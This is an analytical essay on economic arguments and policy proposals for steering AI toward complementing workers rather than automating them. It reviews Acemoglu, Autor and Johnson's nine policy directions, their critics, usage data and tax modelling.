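Even if the estimates are right, they don't fully support the case for pro-worker AI. "Building Pro-Worker AI" defines pro-worker technology in terms of expertise that pays well because it is scarce and useful. The inefficiency Acemoglu and Restrepo describe arises where pay is high for some other reason, such as a union contract or a licensing rule. A firm that replaces a scarce expert with a cheaper machine may be making an efficient choice, even though the expert's knowledge loses value. The rent argument would justify protecting a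 unionized crossing guard as much as an air traffic controller.

The study also ends in 2016 and assumes that machines automated only routine tasks. AI can do non-routine work too, and nobody has measured whether firms aim it at high-rent jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found suggestive evidence that the loss of rents was weakening toward the end of their period, perhaps because firms had automated the jobs with the highest rents first.

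### Why developers might build too little

Developers sell what their customers want, so customers who prefer automation will affect what developers build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several other reasons why developers might favor automation. Leading AI companies already know how to make and sell automation software, and may worry that pro-worker tools would reduce those sales. Start-ups often build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. At the February event, the economists added that established companies often buy promising start-ups, according to The Hamilton Project. Pro-worker tools may also need years of investment, and workers may not want to learn how to use them.

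Only some of these are market failures in the strict sense:

| Reason | Is it a market failure? |
|---|---|
| Customers want automation | Only if rents or a similar distortion cause the preference |
| Companies build on what they already know | Only if they ignore benefits to later innovators |
| A few companies dominate | Yes, if they use their power to block better products |
| Pro-worker tools take longer to develop | Only if investors are too impatient |
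| Workers don't want to retrain | Only if employers underpay for training because trained staff can leave |
| Researchers are devoted to AGI | No, though it could be a costly mistake |

Building on existing knowledge can keep an industry stuck with an inferior technology, which economists call path dependence. Each improvement to automation software makes the next one cheaper to develop, so a company may keep improving that software even if a different kind of tool would be better in the long run. But knowledge can also pass from one technology to another. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, models the switch from fossil fuels to clean energy and finds that this can let the newer technology catch up without massive government intervention.

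Knowledge probably transfers more easily between kinds of AI tool than between kinds of energy technology. The same general-purpose model can power a system that answers customers' calls and one that advises the person answering them. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology". Developers are therefore less likely to be locked into one kind of tool, though they could still lack the right data, sales staff or contacts with the workers who would use pro-worker tools.

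A few companies dominate the AI industry, which is a more plausible explanation for underinvestment in pro-worker AI, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose stronger competition policy partly for this reason. But market power doesn't necessarily favor automation. A company that sells AI to almost every large employer could make money from both automation and pro-worker tools, and would have little reason not to build a profitable tool unless it competed with something the company already sold.

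The pursuit of AGI is different because it concerns what people in the industry believe and value. If they are wrong to neglect pro-worker tools, a rival can profit by building them. That correction may be slow, because training a leading AI model takes a lot of money and the people who can raise it tend to share the goal of AGI. But a widespread error of judgment isn't a cost the market fails to price, and a tax or subsidy designed to correct such a cost wouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

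### What data on AI use can show

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that their evidence for AI leaning toward automation is anecdotal. Some of the most detailed public data come from Anthropic, which studies samples of conversations with its AI model, Claude. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user and the AI work together, and as automation if the user mostly hands the task over.

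Augmentation and automation are roughly in balance on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52 percent of conversations as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. Its figures imply that automation was slightly ahead in the previous report, by 49 percent to 47. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53 percent, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also found a slight rise in augmentation where businesses connect Claude to their own software.

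People delegate more when they use AI agents. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares chat and Cowork, an Anthropic product for general work, with Claude Code, its programming agent. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. Across all tasks, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work.

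The overall share of use that is automated can rise even if the share within each product stays the same, because use can shift toward more automated products. Suppose users automate 45 percent of chats and 80 percent of agent sessions. If agent sessions grow from a tenth of all use to half, the automated share rises from 48.5 to 62.5 percent. The steady numbers for Claude.ai therefore don't rule out a shift toward automation elsewhere.

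Some evidence points the other way. In work typical of higher-paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, but users also took about 1.5 times as many turns as in work typical of lower-paid ones. Anthropic suggests this looks more like augmentation than displacement. Its survey of about 9,700 users found that those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt their skills were becoming more valuable.

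But when someone delegates work to Claude, the work that disappears is often someone else's. A manager who has Claude write reports may do very well, while the analyst who used to write them does not. The survey covered regular Claude users, about 30 percent of whom worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has some interest in how people see its effects on jobs.

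Anthropic's categories don't match the essay's either. When a shop owner spends an hour working on a contract with Claude, Anthropic counts it as augmentation, even if the owner would otherwise have paid a lawyer. It counts a nurse's request that Claude fill in a form as automation, even if this leaves the nurse more time for patients. A quick question also has the same weight in the data as an agent session that replaces days of work.

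Most importantly, these data show how people use AI, while Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make a claim about investment. Testing that claim would require knowing how much developers spend on each kind of tool, and even that wouldn't be enough. If 80 percent of spending went to automation, it could still be the right amount, because automation might be where AI is most useful. Underinvestment means that moving a dollar from its current use to pro-worker tools would do more good, and nobody has measured whether it would.

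The evidence therefore fits the NBER abstract, where Acemoglu and colleagues write only that market failures "may" cause underinvestment, but it is too weak to support the more confident Hamilton Project version.

### What the market might fail to price

Gans argues that economists should begin by asking whether the market underinvests in pro-worker AI. Economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because nobody was paying for the pollution, and he wants advocates of pro-worker AI to identify what the market isn't pricing. He accepts that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson address this briefly, but finds it hard to separate their analysis from the promotion of technologies they happen to like.

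Rents are one reason the market may underinvest in pro-worker AI. They meet Gans's standard because a firm that automates a high-rent job ignores the worker's loss. But they provide a stronger argument against some automation than for particular pro-worker tools.

Innovation spillovers are another. A developer pays the full cost of inventing a tool but gets only part of the benefit, because competitors copy it and customers keep some of the gain. This affects all innovation, so it favors pro-worker AI only if developers capture less of the benefit there. Suppose two tools each cost $100 million to develop:

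| | Total benefit | Share the developer captures | Developer's revenue | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tool | $130 million | 80% | $104 million | Yes |
| Pro-worker tool | $150 million | 60% | $90 million | No |

The market then builds the less valuable tool. The assumption about shares is plausible, because a customer can easily see what it saves on wages, while workers who learn from a tool can take that knowledge to another employer. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson offer no evidence that the shares differ in this way.

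Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) sets out the general position behind this argument. Acemoglu assumes that private companies and scientists are best placed to experiment and innovate, but that the direction of their work can be systematically distorted. The case for intervention therefore requires governments to know which way the distortion goes, but not to be better inventors than companies or to know which industries have a future.

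Jobs also provide meaning, identity and social contact. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their 2021 draft that firms don't take enough account of these benefits because the market doesn't price them efficiently. The closest parallel to pollution may be the damage that concentrated job loss does to families and towns, since a company that closes a plant doesn't pay for the early deaths and family breakdown that may follow. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite research on this harm as a reason to value work, but they don't list it as a market failure, though it would have been one of their better answers to Gans.

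### Steering technology when redistribution is difficult

Korinek and Stiglitz also offer a reason to intervene even when there is no market failure in the strict sense. In their basic model, competitive firms choose the technology that produces the most, and the result is efficient. A government that could move money between people at no cost would choose the same technology and share out the proceeds. A government that can't do this may do better to accept slightly lower output in exchange for a technology that raises the pay of poorer people.

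One version of the model asks what share of tasks to automate. Suppose capital makes up 40 percent of the economy's resources and labor 60 percent. Firms then automate 40 percent of tasks, which maximizes output, and workers receive 60 percent of income. If the government holds automation to 30 percent of tasks, workers receive 70 percent of a slightly smaller total:

| | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
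|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose: 40% of tasks automated | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Government limits automation to 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| Firms choose, and a costless transfer follows | 100 | 68.5 | 31.5 |

Limiting automation raises workers' income by 14 percent and reduces the economy's output by about 2 percent. The costless transfer is better, since workers get the same amount and capital owners keep 2.1 more. But real taxes and benefits can reduce output by discouraging work and investment. In this example, limiting automation becomes the better choice if each dollar that reaches workers through the tax system reduces output by more than about 25 cents.

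In the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering technology to raise demand for labor is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering first increase because more workers need help. Past a critical threshold, they decline because there is less to gain from raising demand for labor, and the best policy relies more on redistribution. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI toward complementing workers now and using the time this gains to build other ways of sharing income.

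The argument depends on its assumption about redistribution, which seems reasonable for the United States, where large permanent transfers to people without jobs would be politically difficult. But the same politics could also block or distort efforts to steer technology. A government that can't pass a tax on capital owners may not be able to pass a limit on automation that costs them even more.

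Costinot and Werning (2019) reach a more optimistic conclusion about technology. They study a government that can tax income and the firms that use a new technology, but can't compensate every loser individually. They find that technological progress is still always welcome, and that its value is the same as it would be with perfect redistribution. They also derive formulas for taxing technologies such as robots, so their result mainly counts against trying to prevent automation technologies from being invented, not against taxing their use.

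Korinek and Stiglitz also wouldn't favor quite the same technologies as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. In a 2021 draft, they find that if capital and labor are complements, which they consider more plausible, a government that wants higher wages should favor innovations that improve machines over ones that make workers more productive. It should also give more weight to workers with low incomes. They list navigation systems as an example of AI that complements human labor, because people who don't know a city can use them to work as drivers. But by the definition in *Building Pro-Worker AI*, the same systems made veteran drivers' expertise less valuable.

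## The nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for American governments to encourage pro-worker AI. Governments could use their spending on health care and education, build up their own AI expertise, fund research, run prize competitions, change the tax code, enforce antitrust law more strictly, give workers more of a voice, protect people's ownership of their expertise, and loosen occupational licensing. The proposals fill about three pages and include no budgets or draft laws.

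### Public spending on health care and education

In 2023 the United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care, about 18 percent of its economy, and government insurance programs paid 43 percent of the bill. Education accounts for about another 6 percent of the economy. Public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools and 39 percent of spending on colleges and universities. Acemoglu and colleagues call the public "already the majority stakeholder" in both sectors, but by these figures that is true only of schools.

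Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson chose health care and education because both employ many highly trained people who make decisions about one patient or pupil at a time. Productivity in such work has grown slowly, and AI that supports their judgment might help it grow faster.

A government can influence developers without doing most of the spending, because developers build what customers will pay for. For example, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, could change what they pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Medicare generally pays a nurse practitioner 85 percent of a doctor's fee for the same service. Suppose the doctor's fee for a complicated visit is $100, and a nurse practitioner could handle the visit only with an AI tool. The visit would cost the clinic $87, including $12 for the tool. If Medicare paid $85, the clinic would lose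 $2, so it wouldn't buy the tool. If Medicare paid $95, the clinic would make $8, and developers would gain a new group of customers. If Medicare instead paid for diagnoses by software alone, developers would have more reason to build that kind of software.

Acemoglu and colleagues give two precedents. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 rewarded hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. The E-Rate program, which Congress established in 1996, subsidizes internet connections for schools and libraries. By 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had WiFi.

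Both programs spread a technology quickly, but neither is good evidence that public money can make a technology serve the people who work with it. Electronic records gave doctors a lot of typing, and hospitals often couldn't exchange records with hospitals that had bought a different company's system. Sinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, observed 57 American doctors and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Some of that paperwork existed before computers, but the new systems clearly hadn't freed doctors to concentrate on medicine. Many practices hired scribes to do the typing, a new job that didn't require much expertise.

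The evidence on E-Rate is similar. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) estimated that by 2000 the subsidy had given California about 66 percent more classrooms with internet access than it would otherwise have had. They found no clear effect on pupils' test scores.

Hospitals with electronic records and classrooms with WiFi are easy to count, so the government could tell whether it was getting what it paid for. A program for pro-worker AI would have to pay for something harder to measure, such as whether a tool lets nurses handle more difficult cases. If the program only paid hospitals and schools to adopt AI, it might repeat the experience with health records.

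Public buyers may also want automation. In their 2023 memo, Acemoglu and colleagues worried that "cash-strapped school districts" would be drawn to AI that seems to reduce labor costs, and might use it to automate teaching and grading. Such districts have much the same incentive as private firms to save on wages. For public spending to favor pro-worker AI, state or federal governments would therefore need to attach conditions to the money, or give districts enough that they don't have to choose the cheapest option.

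### Government expertise, grants and prizes

Setting such conditions takes people who understand AI. Acemoglu and colleagues want a consultative AI division within the federal government to advise other agencies. They don't expect the government to become a leading developer of AI or to dictate exactly how schools and hospitals use it. Expertise in government doesn't by itself favor any particular kind of AI, but several other measures would probably fail without it. Hiring experts would be difficult because AI companies pay so well. To address this, the 2023 memo proposed a "high-prestige" federal AI service whose experts would not work for technology companies, directly or indirectly.

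Research grants could favor pro-worker AI more directly by paying for knowledge that private companies have little reason to produce. The most relevant research is on how to design AI that improves people's decisions, since some combinations of people and AI do worse than one of them alone. Companies may invest too little in this research because competitors could easily copy a good design.

The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "surely enough money to move the needle". But the large AI companies spend far more, and in 2020 industry hired nearly 70 percent of new American AI PhDs, up from 21 percent in 2004. Federal grants are therefore unlikely to change the overall direction of AI research, but they could make a real difference in a neglected area such as pro-worker AI.

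Public funding can also keep bad projects going. To limit this risk, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest prize competitions like those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In these competitions, officials set a goal and reward whoever reaches it, rather than paying a company to meet a specification as they would in a normal purchase. China does something similar on a larger scale when it subsidizes many competing firms in an industry, most of which eventually fail. The three economists doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

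The 2023 memo credits DARPA's competitions with fostering self-driving cars and dexterous robots. These examples suggest that prizes can speed up a technology, but both technologies automate human work. A prize favors pro-worker AI only if its goal does, as with a prize for the tool that most improves nurses' diagnoses. A prize for the most accurate medical diagnosis would instead reward a system that works alone.

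### Taxes on workers and machines

Employers pay more tax when they hire a person than when they buy a machine to do the same work. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measured the difference by comparing effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes and deductions that apply to wages or to income from capital.

The effective tax rate is 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The labor rate consists mostly of income and payroll taxes. It rises to 33.5 percent if one counts the public benefits people lose when they earn more. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000 and 10 percent in the 2010s, and fell to 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts.

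A simple example shows how taxes alone can make a machine the cheaper choice. Suppose a worker is willing to do a job for $30 an hour after tax, and the owners of a machine that does the same job need $35 an hour after tax to cover their costs. Treating each tax as a share of everything the firm pays,

cost to the firm = amount received after tax ÷ (1 − tax rate)

| | Worker | Machine | Firm chooses |
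|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $30.00 | $35.00 | Worker |
| Labor taxed at 25.5%, machine at 5% | $40.27 | $36.84 | Machine |
| Both taxed at 20% | $37.50 | $43.75 | Worker |

At current rates, an employer would choose the machine even though it uses $5 an hour more of society's resources than the worker. The employer would still choose it at any after-tax cost up to $38.26, about 27.5 percent more than the worker's. This also gives developers more reason to build such machines.

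The example probably exaggerates the effect of a higher tax on machines. Much of a machine's cost is wear, power and replacement, and a tax on investment income may fall only on the investor's return. If only $5 of the machine's $35 is return, taxing that $5 at 25.5 percent instead of 5 percent raises the machine's hourly cost from $35.26 to $36.71. The worker costs $40.27, so the firm still buys the machine. Cutting the tax on the worker's pay to below about 15 percent would save the job.

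Congress has since moved further from what the essay recommends. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of software and equipment from their taxable income in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. This allowance later began to shrink, but a 2025 law restored it permanently. The first-year deduction did much to lower the rate to 5 percent. That figure comes from the 2020 study, so it doesn't reflect every later change in the tax code.

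Deducting a machine's cost immediately saves a firm only a little more than deducting it over several years. On a $100,000 machine, a firm that pays the 21 percent corporate tax saves $21,000 at once. If it had to deduct the cost in five equal annual parts, starting immediately, it would save the same $21,000 over four years, worth about $19,100 today at 5 percent interest. The faster deduction is therefore worth about $1,900, or 2 percent of the machine's price, which is enough to change only close decisions. Defenders of the 2025 law can also point out that firms have always deducted wages immediately, so the law treats machines more like workers in this respect. Most of the remaining gap between the taxes on machines and on workers comes from the taxes on wages.

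The 2020 study also estimated which tax rates would make households best off while raising the same revenue. The answer was about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, which would increase employment by 4 percent. That goes further than the essay, which asks only for equal rates. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo compared several ways to create jobs as well:

| Policy | Rise in employment | Cost to the government per job |
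|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts in taxes on capital, 2000 to the mid-2010s | 1.0% | Over $162,000 |
| Cut in labor tax to 21.1%, with capital taxed at 20% | 3.6% | Under $46,000 |
| Capital taxed at 8.6%, plus an 11.4% automation tax | 2.4% | $67,000 |

These results depend on a model of how readily firms replace workers with machines, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact amounts. The ranking makes sense because a lower tax on labor directly encourages hiring, while a lower tax on machines encourages firms to buy machines that replace workers as well as machines that need them.

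A higher tax on all software and equipment is a crude way to promote pro-worker AI. It would raise the cost of both the imagined AMT Assistant for aircraft mechanics and the Automator that makes the mechanics' training worthless, since both are software. A payroll tax cut is better targeted because it lowers the cost of employing the trained mechanic the Assistant still needs, which makes the Assistant cheaper relative to the Automator. The cut would have to come with other taxes or lower spending, though, because payroll taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare.

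An automation tax would separate the two tools in principle. The study's preferred rate under the current tax system is about 10 percent, so a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10 percent. But tax officials would have to decide which purchases count as automation, and companies would have an incentive to describe their software as an assistant.

In 2026 both parties became interested in taxing AI, though not necessarily to change its direction. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, reports that President Trump wants AI companies to give "something back to the public" and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley is open to taxing them. Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such taxes would hurt the workers they are meant to help. The earlier result that better machines can raise wages partly supports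 his argument. But an argument against taxing AI companies' profits doesn't settle whether labor and capital should be treated equally, which is a different policy.

### Antitrust and worker voice

Start-ups have reason to build what the dominant AI companies want to buy, and those companies earn much of their profit from automation software and digital advertising. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend scrutinizing mergers more closely and acting against companies that sell below cost to drive out competitors. If a start-up can't expect a large company to buy it, it has to find customers, some of whom might want pro-worker tools.

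That mechanism is plausible, but the essay offers no case in which antitrust enforcement changed the kind of technology an industry produced. More competition would presumably lead to more tools of every kind, including those that automate work. Some founders and investors also back start-ups only because they hope to sell them, so blocking sales could reduce the number of start-ups. Antitrust enforcement is easier to justify as a way to lower prices and limit private power than as a way to promote pro-worker AI.

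Worker voice means giving employees and their organizations a say in which AI their employers use and how. Workers often know which parts of a job waste their time and which need their judgment, so they could help an employer choose tools that complement their skills. The essay mentions labor unions and other civil society organizations, and suggests updating health and safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive surveillance. The 2023 memo was more specific about where AI could put workers at risk, naming hiring, firing and monitoring.

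The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is one precedent for workers negotiating over technology as well as pay. Under it, studios can't require a writer to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give a writer comes from AI. Another precedent is German law, which gives elected works councils a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

The essay's own reasoning implies, however, that stronger unions could also lead to more automation, since employers may buy machines to weaken a union or avoid its higher wages. A union that can negotiate over pay but not over machines has no way to stop this. This suggests that giving unions a say over technology would do more for pro-worker AI than increasing their bargaining power in general.

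### Ownership of expertise

The essay's section on "expertise theft" covers two groups. The first is writers, artists, translators and others whose published work AI companies use as training data without asking or paying. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the Napster era, around 2000, when millions of people used that service to share music without paying for it. They reject the view that creators deserve nothing when a machine trained on their work competes with them, though they don't claim that all AI training is theft.

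American law on this is still developing. In 2025, trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other courts, reached different answers on whether training counts as fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A Delaware court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to train a rival research tool. In California, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 each for roughly 500,000 books. Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing works.

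Payments on this scale wouldn't protect anyone's livelihood. A translator who owned all the rights to 20 translated books would receive $60,000, which is useful but much less than the income from a career. The legal right to refuse might be worth more than the payment, but only if most translators used it.

The second group consists of employees whose recorded work trains their replacement. Stronger copyright wouldn't help most of them. Under American law, the employer normally owns what employees write or design as part of their job. Copyright also covers the particular words or images a person produces, not the method or skill behind them. If a company records how its best technicians diagnose faults, stronger copyright would mostly strengthen the company's rights. Employees would need a new kind of right, such as one to refuse to be recorded for AI training or to receive a share of what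 the resulting system earns.

Even that might not be enough if each employee had to negotiate alone. Suppose a call center has 100 agents and needs recordings from only 20 of them to train a system that would cost every agent $10,000 in lost pay. An agent who expects 20 others to accept will lose the $10,000 anyway, so it makes sense to accept even a few hundred dollars. At $500 each, the company could pay $10,000 in total for recordings that cost its staff $1 million. If the agents negotiated together, they could refuse any offer below $1 million. Ownership of expertise therefore works best combined with worker voice.

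It is also unclear whether such rights would favor pro-worker AI, because they would raise the price of expert data for every developer, including those that build collaborative tools. Schneider Electric's assistant for engineers, one of the essay's examples, learned from problems that experienced staff had documented. If the company had needed their consent and had to buy that data from them, the assistant would have cost more to build. Employees could charge less for data used to train tools that help them than for data used to train tools that replace them, but they would need to know in advance which kind they were training, and a company could later use the same data for the other kind.

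The strongest reason for these rights may be that they encourage people to keep producing knowledge. Technicians have good reason not to write down a solution if they expect it to help replace them. Paying them each time a system uses the solution would give them a reason to share it and to learn enough to find the next one.

### Occupational licensing

Even if AI enables nurse practitioners to do some of what doctors do, they still need legal permission to do it. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common conditions. Some American states let them work independently, while others require a doctor's supervision. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has for decades opposed giving nurse practitioners wider powers. Acemoglu and colleagues expect similar conflicts between paralegals and lawyers and between junior and senior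 craft workers.

Licensing rules can reduce demand for pro-worker tools. A clinic won't buy an AI tool that helps a nurse practitioner with a task that only a doctor may legally perform. Looser rules would create demand for such tools without a subsidy.

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) compared American states with different licensing rules. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and doctors earned more. Strict rules also raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of fewer infant deaths or lower malpractice premiums. Looser rules therefore seem to help nurse practitioners and patients but reduce doctors' earnings.

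The evidence on quality is more mixed for difficult cases. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied emergency departments that treat American veterans. On average, patients of nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more avoidable hospital admissions afterwards than patients of doctors. But the best nurse practitioners did better than many doctors. Good AI support might narrow the average gap, and a government could test this before changing the rules everywhere.

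Of the authors' policies, licensing reform also fits their definition of pro-worker least well. A tool that lets nurse practitioners do doctors' work is expertise-leveling. Such tools are not "unambiguously pro-worker" because of the competition they create, and looser licensing adds to that competition. Gans suggests that anyone who thinks the reform is pro-worker should "just ask a doctor".

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could reply that they never promised to protect every worker's scarcity, and that nurse practitioners' expertise becomes more useful. That reply relies on their looser test, since the strict test would rule out their own proposal for licensing reform. They would be more consistent if they said openly that they are willing to reduce some highly paid workers' incomes so that more people can do valuable work.

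The recommendation is milder than its heading, "Loosening up licensure". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write only that policymakers "could attend closely to this dynamic". Gans describes the proposal as getting rid of occupational licensing, which goes well beyond what they wrote.

Loosening these rules could also go too far for the authors' purposes if it lets software do a task alone, which automates the task instead of expanding what workers such as nurse practitioners can do with AI. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's involvement.

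### How the list has changed

The 2023 memo, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, recommended five federal policies: equal taxes on labor and machines, limits on workplace surveillance, more research funding, an AI center of expertise in government, and the use of that expertise to certify technology for public schools and health programs. All but certification reappear in some form in the February 2026 essay. Prize competitions, part of the research proposal in 2023, became a separate item, and the limits on surveillance became part of the item on worker voice. The items on antitrust, ownership of expertise and licensing are new.

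The authors also became more cautious in their recommendations. On taxes, the memo says "we should aim to create a more symmetric tax structure", while the essay says that policy "could aim" to do so. Dropping certification is a loss, since it was the only proposal that would have had officials check whether products sold as complementary to people really were. Such checks would be difficult, but public buyers will have to make similar judgments anyway if they want to favor pro-worker tools.

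Acemoglu has kept adding to the list, and his July 2026 essay proposes four policies, according to Huxiu: equal tax rates for labor and capital, subsidized demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets for high-quality data that would support experts who create and sell it. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes their aims, which are to create corporate demand for pro-worker tools, prove that the approach works, make room for new business models, and "invest in the infrastructure for pro-worker AI".

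This shorter list is better organized than the original nine, because each policy has a clear purpose. Demonstration projects seem especially useful because the essay's examples include almost no measurements of pay, and a subsidized trial could provide some. If a tool for electricians raised productivity and wages in ten companies, other companies would have a reason to buy it without a subsidy.

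The advertising tax is harder to connect with pro-worker AI. It is meant to weaken the dominance of companies that make their money by collecting data and selling advertisements, which could leave more room for newcomers. But it wouldn't affect a company that earns its money by selling automation software to employers, and it might push advertising companies further into that business.

Data markets extend the proposal on ownership of expertise. A market would let electricians or nurses sell what they know to developers of specialized tools. It has the same weakness as ownership rights alone, since a buyer could use the data to build tools that replace these workers.

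Some of the later ideas help workers without changing AI. In an April 2026 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, Acemoglu and Autor discussed wage insurance, along with property rights in data (transcribed by Singju Post, 2026). Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. If someone who earned $60,000 can find only a $45,000 job, insurance that covers half the gap pays $7,500 a year. A federal program for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition worked similarly. Acemoglu also told Fortune (2026) that the United States may need wealth taxes to reduce inequality, but said that taxing the rich is "not enough".

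Wage insurance helps people who lose old tasks and don't get new ones, a group that the original nine policies largely leave out. It reduces their losses whether or not anyone succeeds in steering AI, so it would be worth having even if the rest of the program failed.

Acemoglu's other articles that summer focused more on the goal than on particular measures. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), published in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI need not increase inequality as earlier digital technology did. In an August article in *Nature*, he asked people to stop talking about AGI and build tools that value human experience. In the French translation, *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale* (2026), he says he signed the public statement "We Must Act Now" to draw policymakers' attention to the possible replacement of human labor.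 In his July essay, he had already called a change of perspective more important than any "silver bullet policy".

### Do the measures follow from the diagnosis?

Gans calls the nine directions "a laundry list of unobjectionable policies" with no obvious link to anything that biases AI in the wrong direction. His objection is easy to test by checking whether each measure addresses one of the reasons the essay gives for firms and developers neglecting pro-worker AI.

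| Measure | Problem it would address | Is the problem in that account? |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education spending | Developers expect customers to want automation | Yes |
| Government expertise | Officials can't judge AI tools | No |
| Research grants | Pro-worker tools take years of investment | Yes |
| Prize competitions | Public funding can keep weak projects alive | No |
| Equal taxes | The tax code makes machines artificially cheap | No |
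| Antitrust | A few companies dominate the industry | Yes |
| Worker voice | Managers use technology to weaken workers | Yes |
| Ownership of expertise | Developers use people's work without paying | No |
| Looser licensing | Established professionals keep out newcomers | No |

Gans's charge is too strong, because four of the nine directions follow from the diagnosis. Two more, government expertise and prizes, are ways to carry out other measures well and shouldn't be expected to correct a market failure by themselves. The remaining three are more puzzling because they address taxes, unpaid training data and licensing, which are among the clearest distortions in the paper but appear only in the discussion of remedies. The tax code and licensing are also failures of government rather than of the market. Gans is right that the paper doesn't connect its causes and policies well, but including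 these three in the diagnosis could have answered much of his criticism.

None of the nine measures is designed to correct the best-measured failure, the automation of high-rent jobs. Even the 2020 study's automation tax wouldn't stop the $35 machine in the earlier example, which replaces a $40 worker at a net loss to society. The machine cuts the firm's costs by 12.5 percent, and the tax blocks automation only when the savings are no more than about 10 percent. A 13 percent tax would stop this machine and still allow the $20 machine that benefits society.

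Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also say that workers may lack the skills to use pro-worker tools or be reluctant to learn them, but none of the nine directions is a training program. The tax proposal would help a little, since it covers the cost of training as well as hiring. AEI, which opposes steering AI, does recommend public investment in education and training, along with competitive markets and stronger safety nets.

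## Whether governments can steer AI toward complementing workers

The nine measures can achieve little if nobody can change the direction of AI development. In July 2026 hundreds of economists endorsed trying to change it, and the blogger Noah Smith argued that doing so was close to impossible.

### The statement "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a three-paragraph statement. They write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could change the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the institutions and incentives to "steer AI in a direction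 that complements humans and benefits society".

The organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The laureates who signed include Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, The Decoder reports. All the co-directors of the MIT Stone Center signed, including Autor and Johnson, according to the center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

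Nearly 2,000 people had signed the text by 15 July. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Tyler Cowen among them, though that same day he disputed Acemoglu's account of automation. A text that both men can sign commits its signers to little. The political scientist Dave Karpf, quoted on the economist Brad DeLong's blog, called it "substance-free" and thought its purpose was to put famous names under an urgent title.

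Acemoglu took the wording more seriously. He said the organizers had approached him with a first version that he could not sign, and that he helped revise it. He "wholeheartedly" agreed with the ending, and added that "steering AI must be a first priority" because the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

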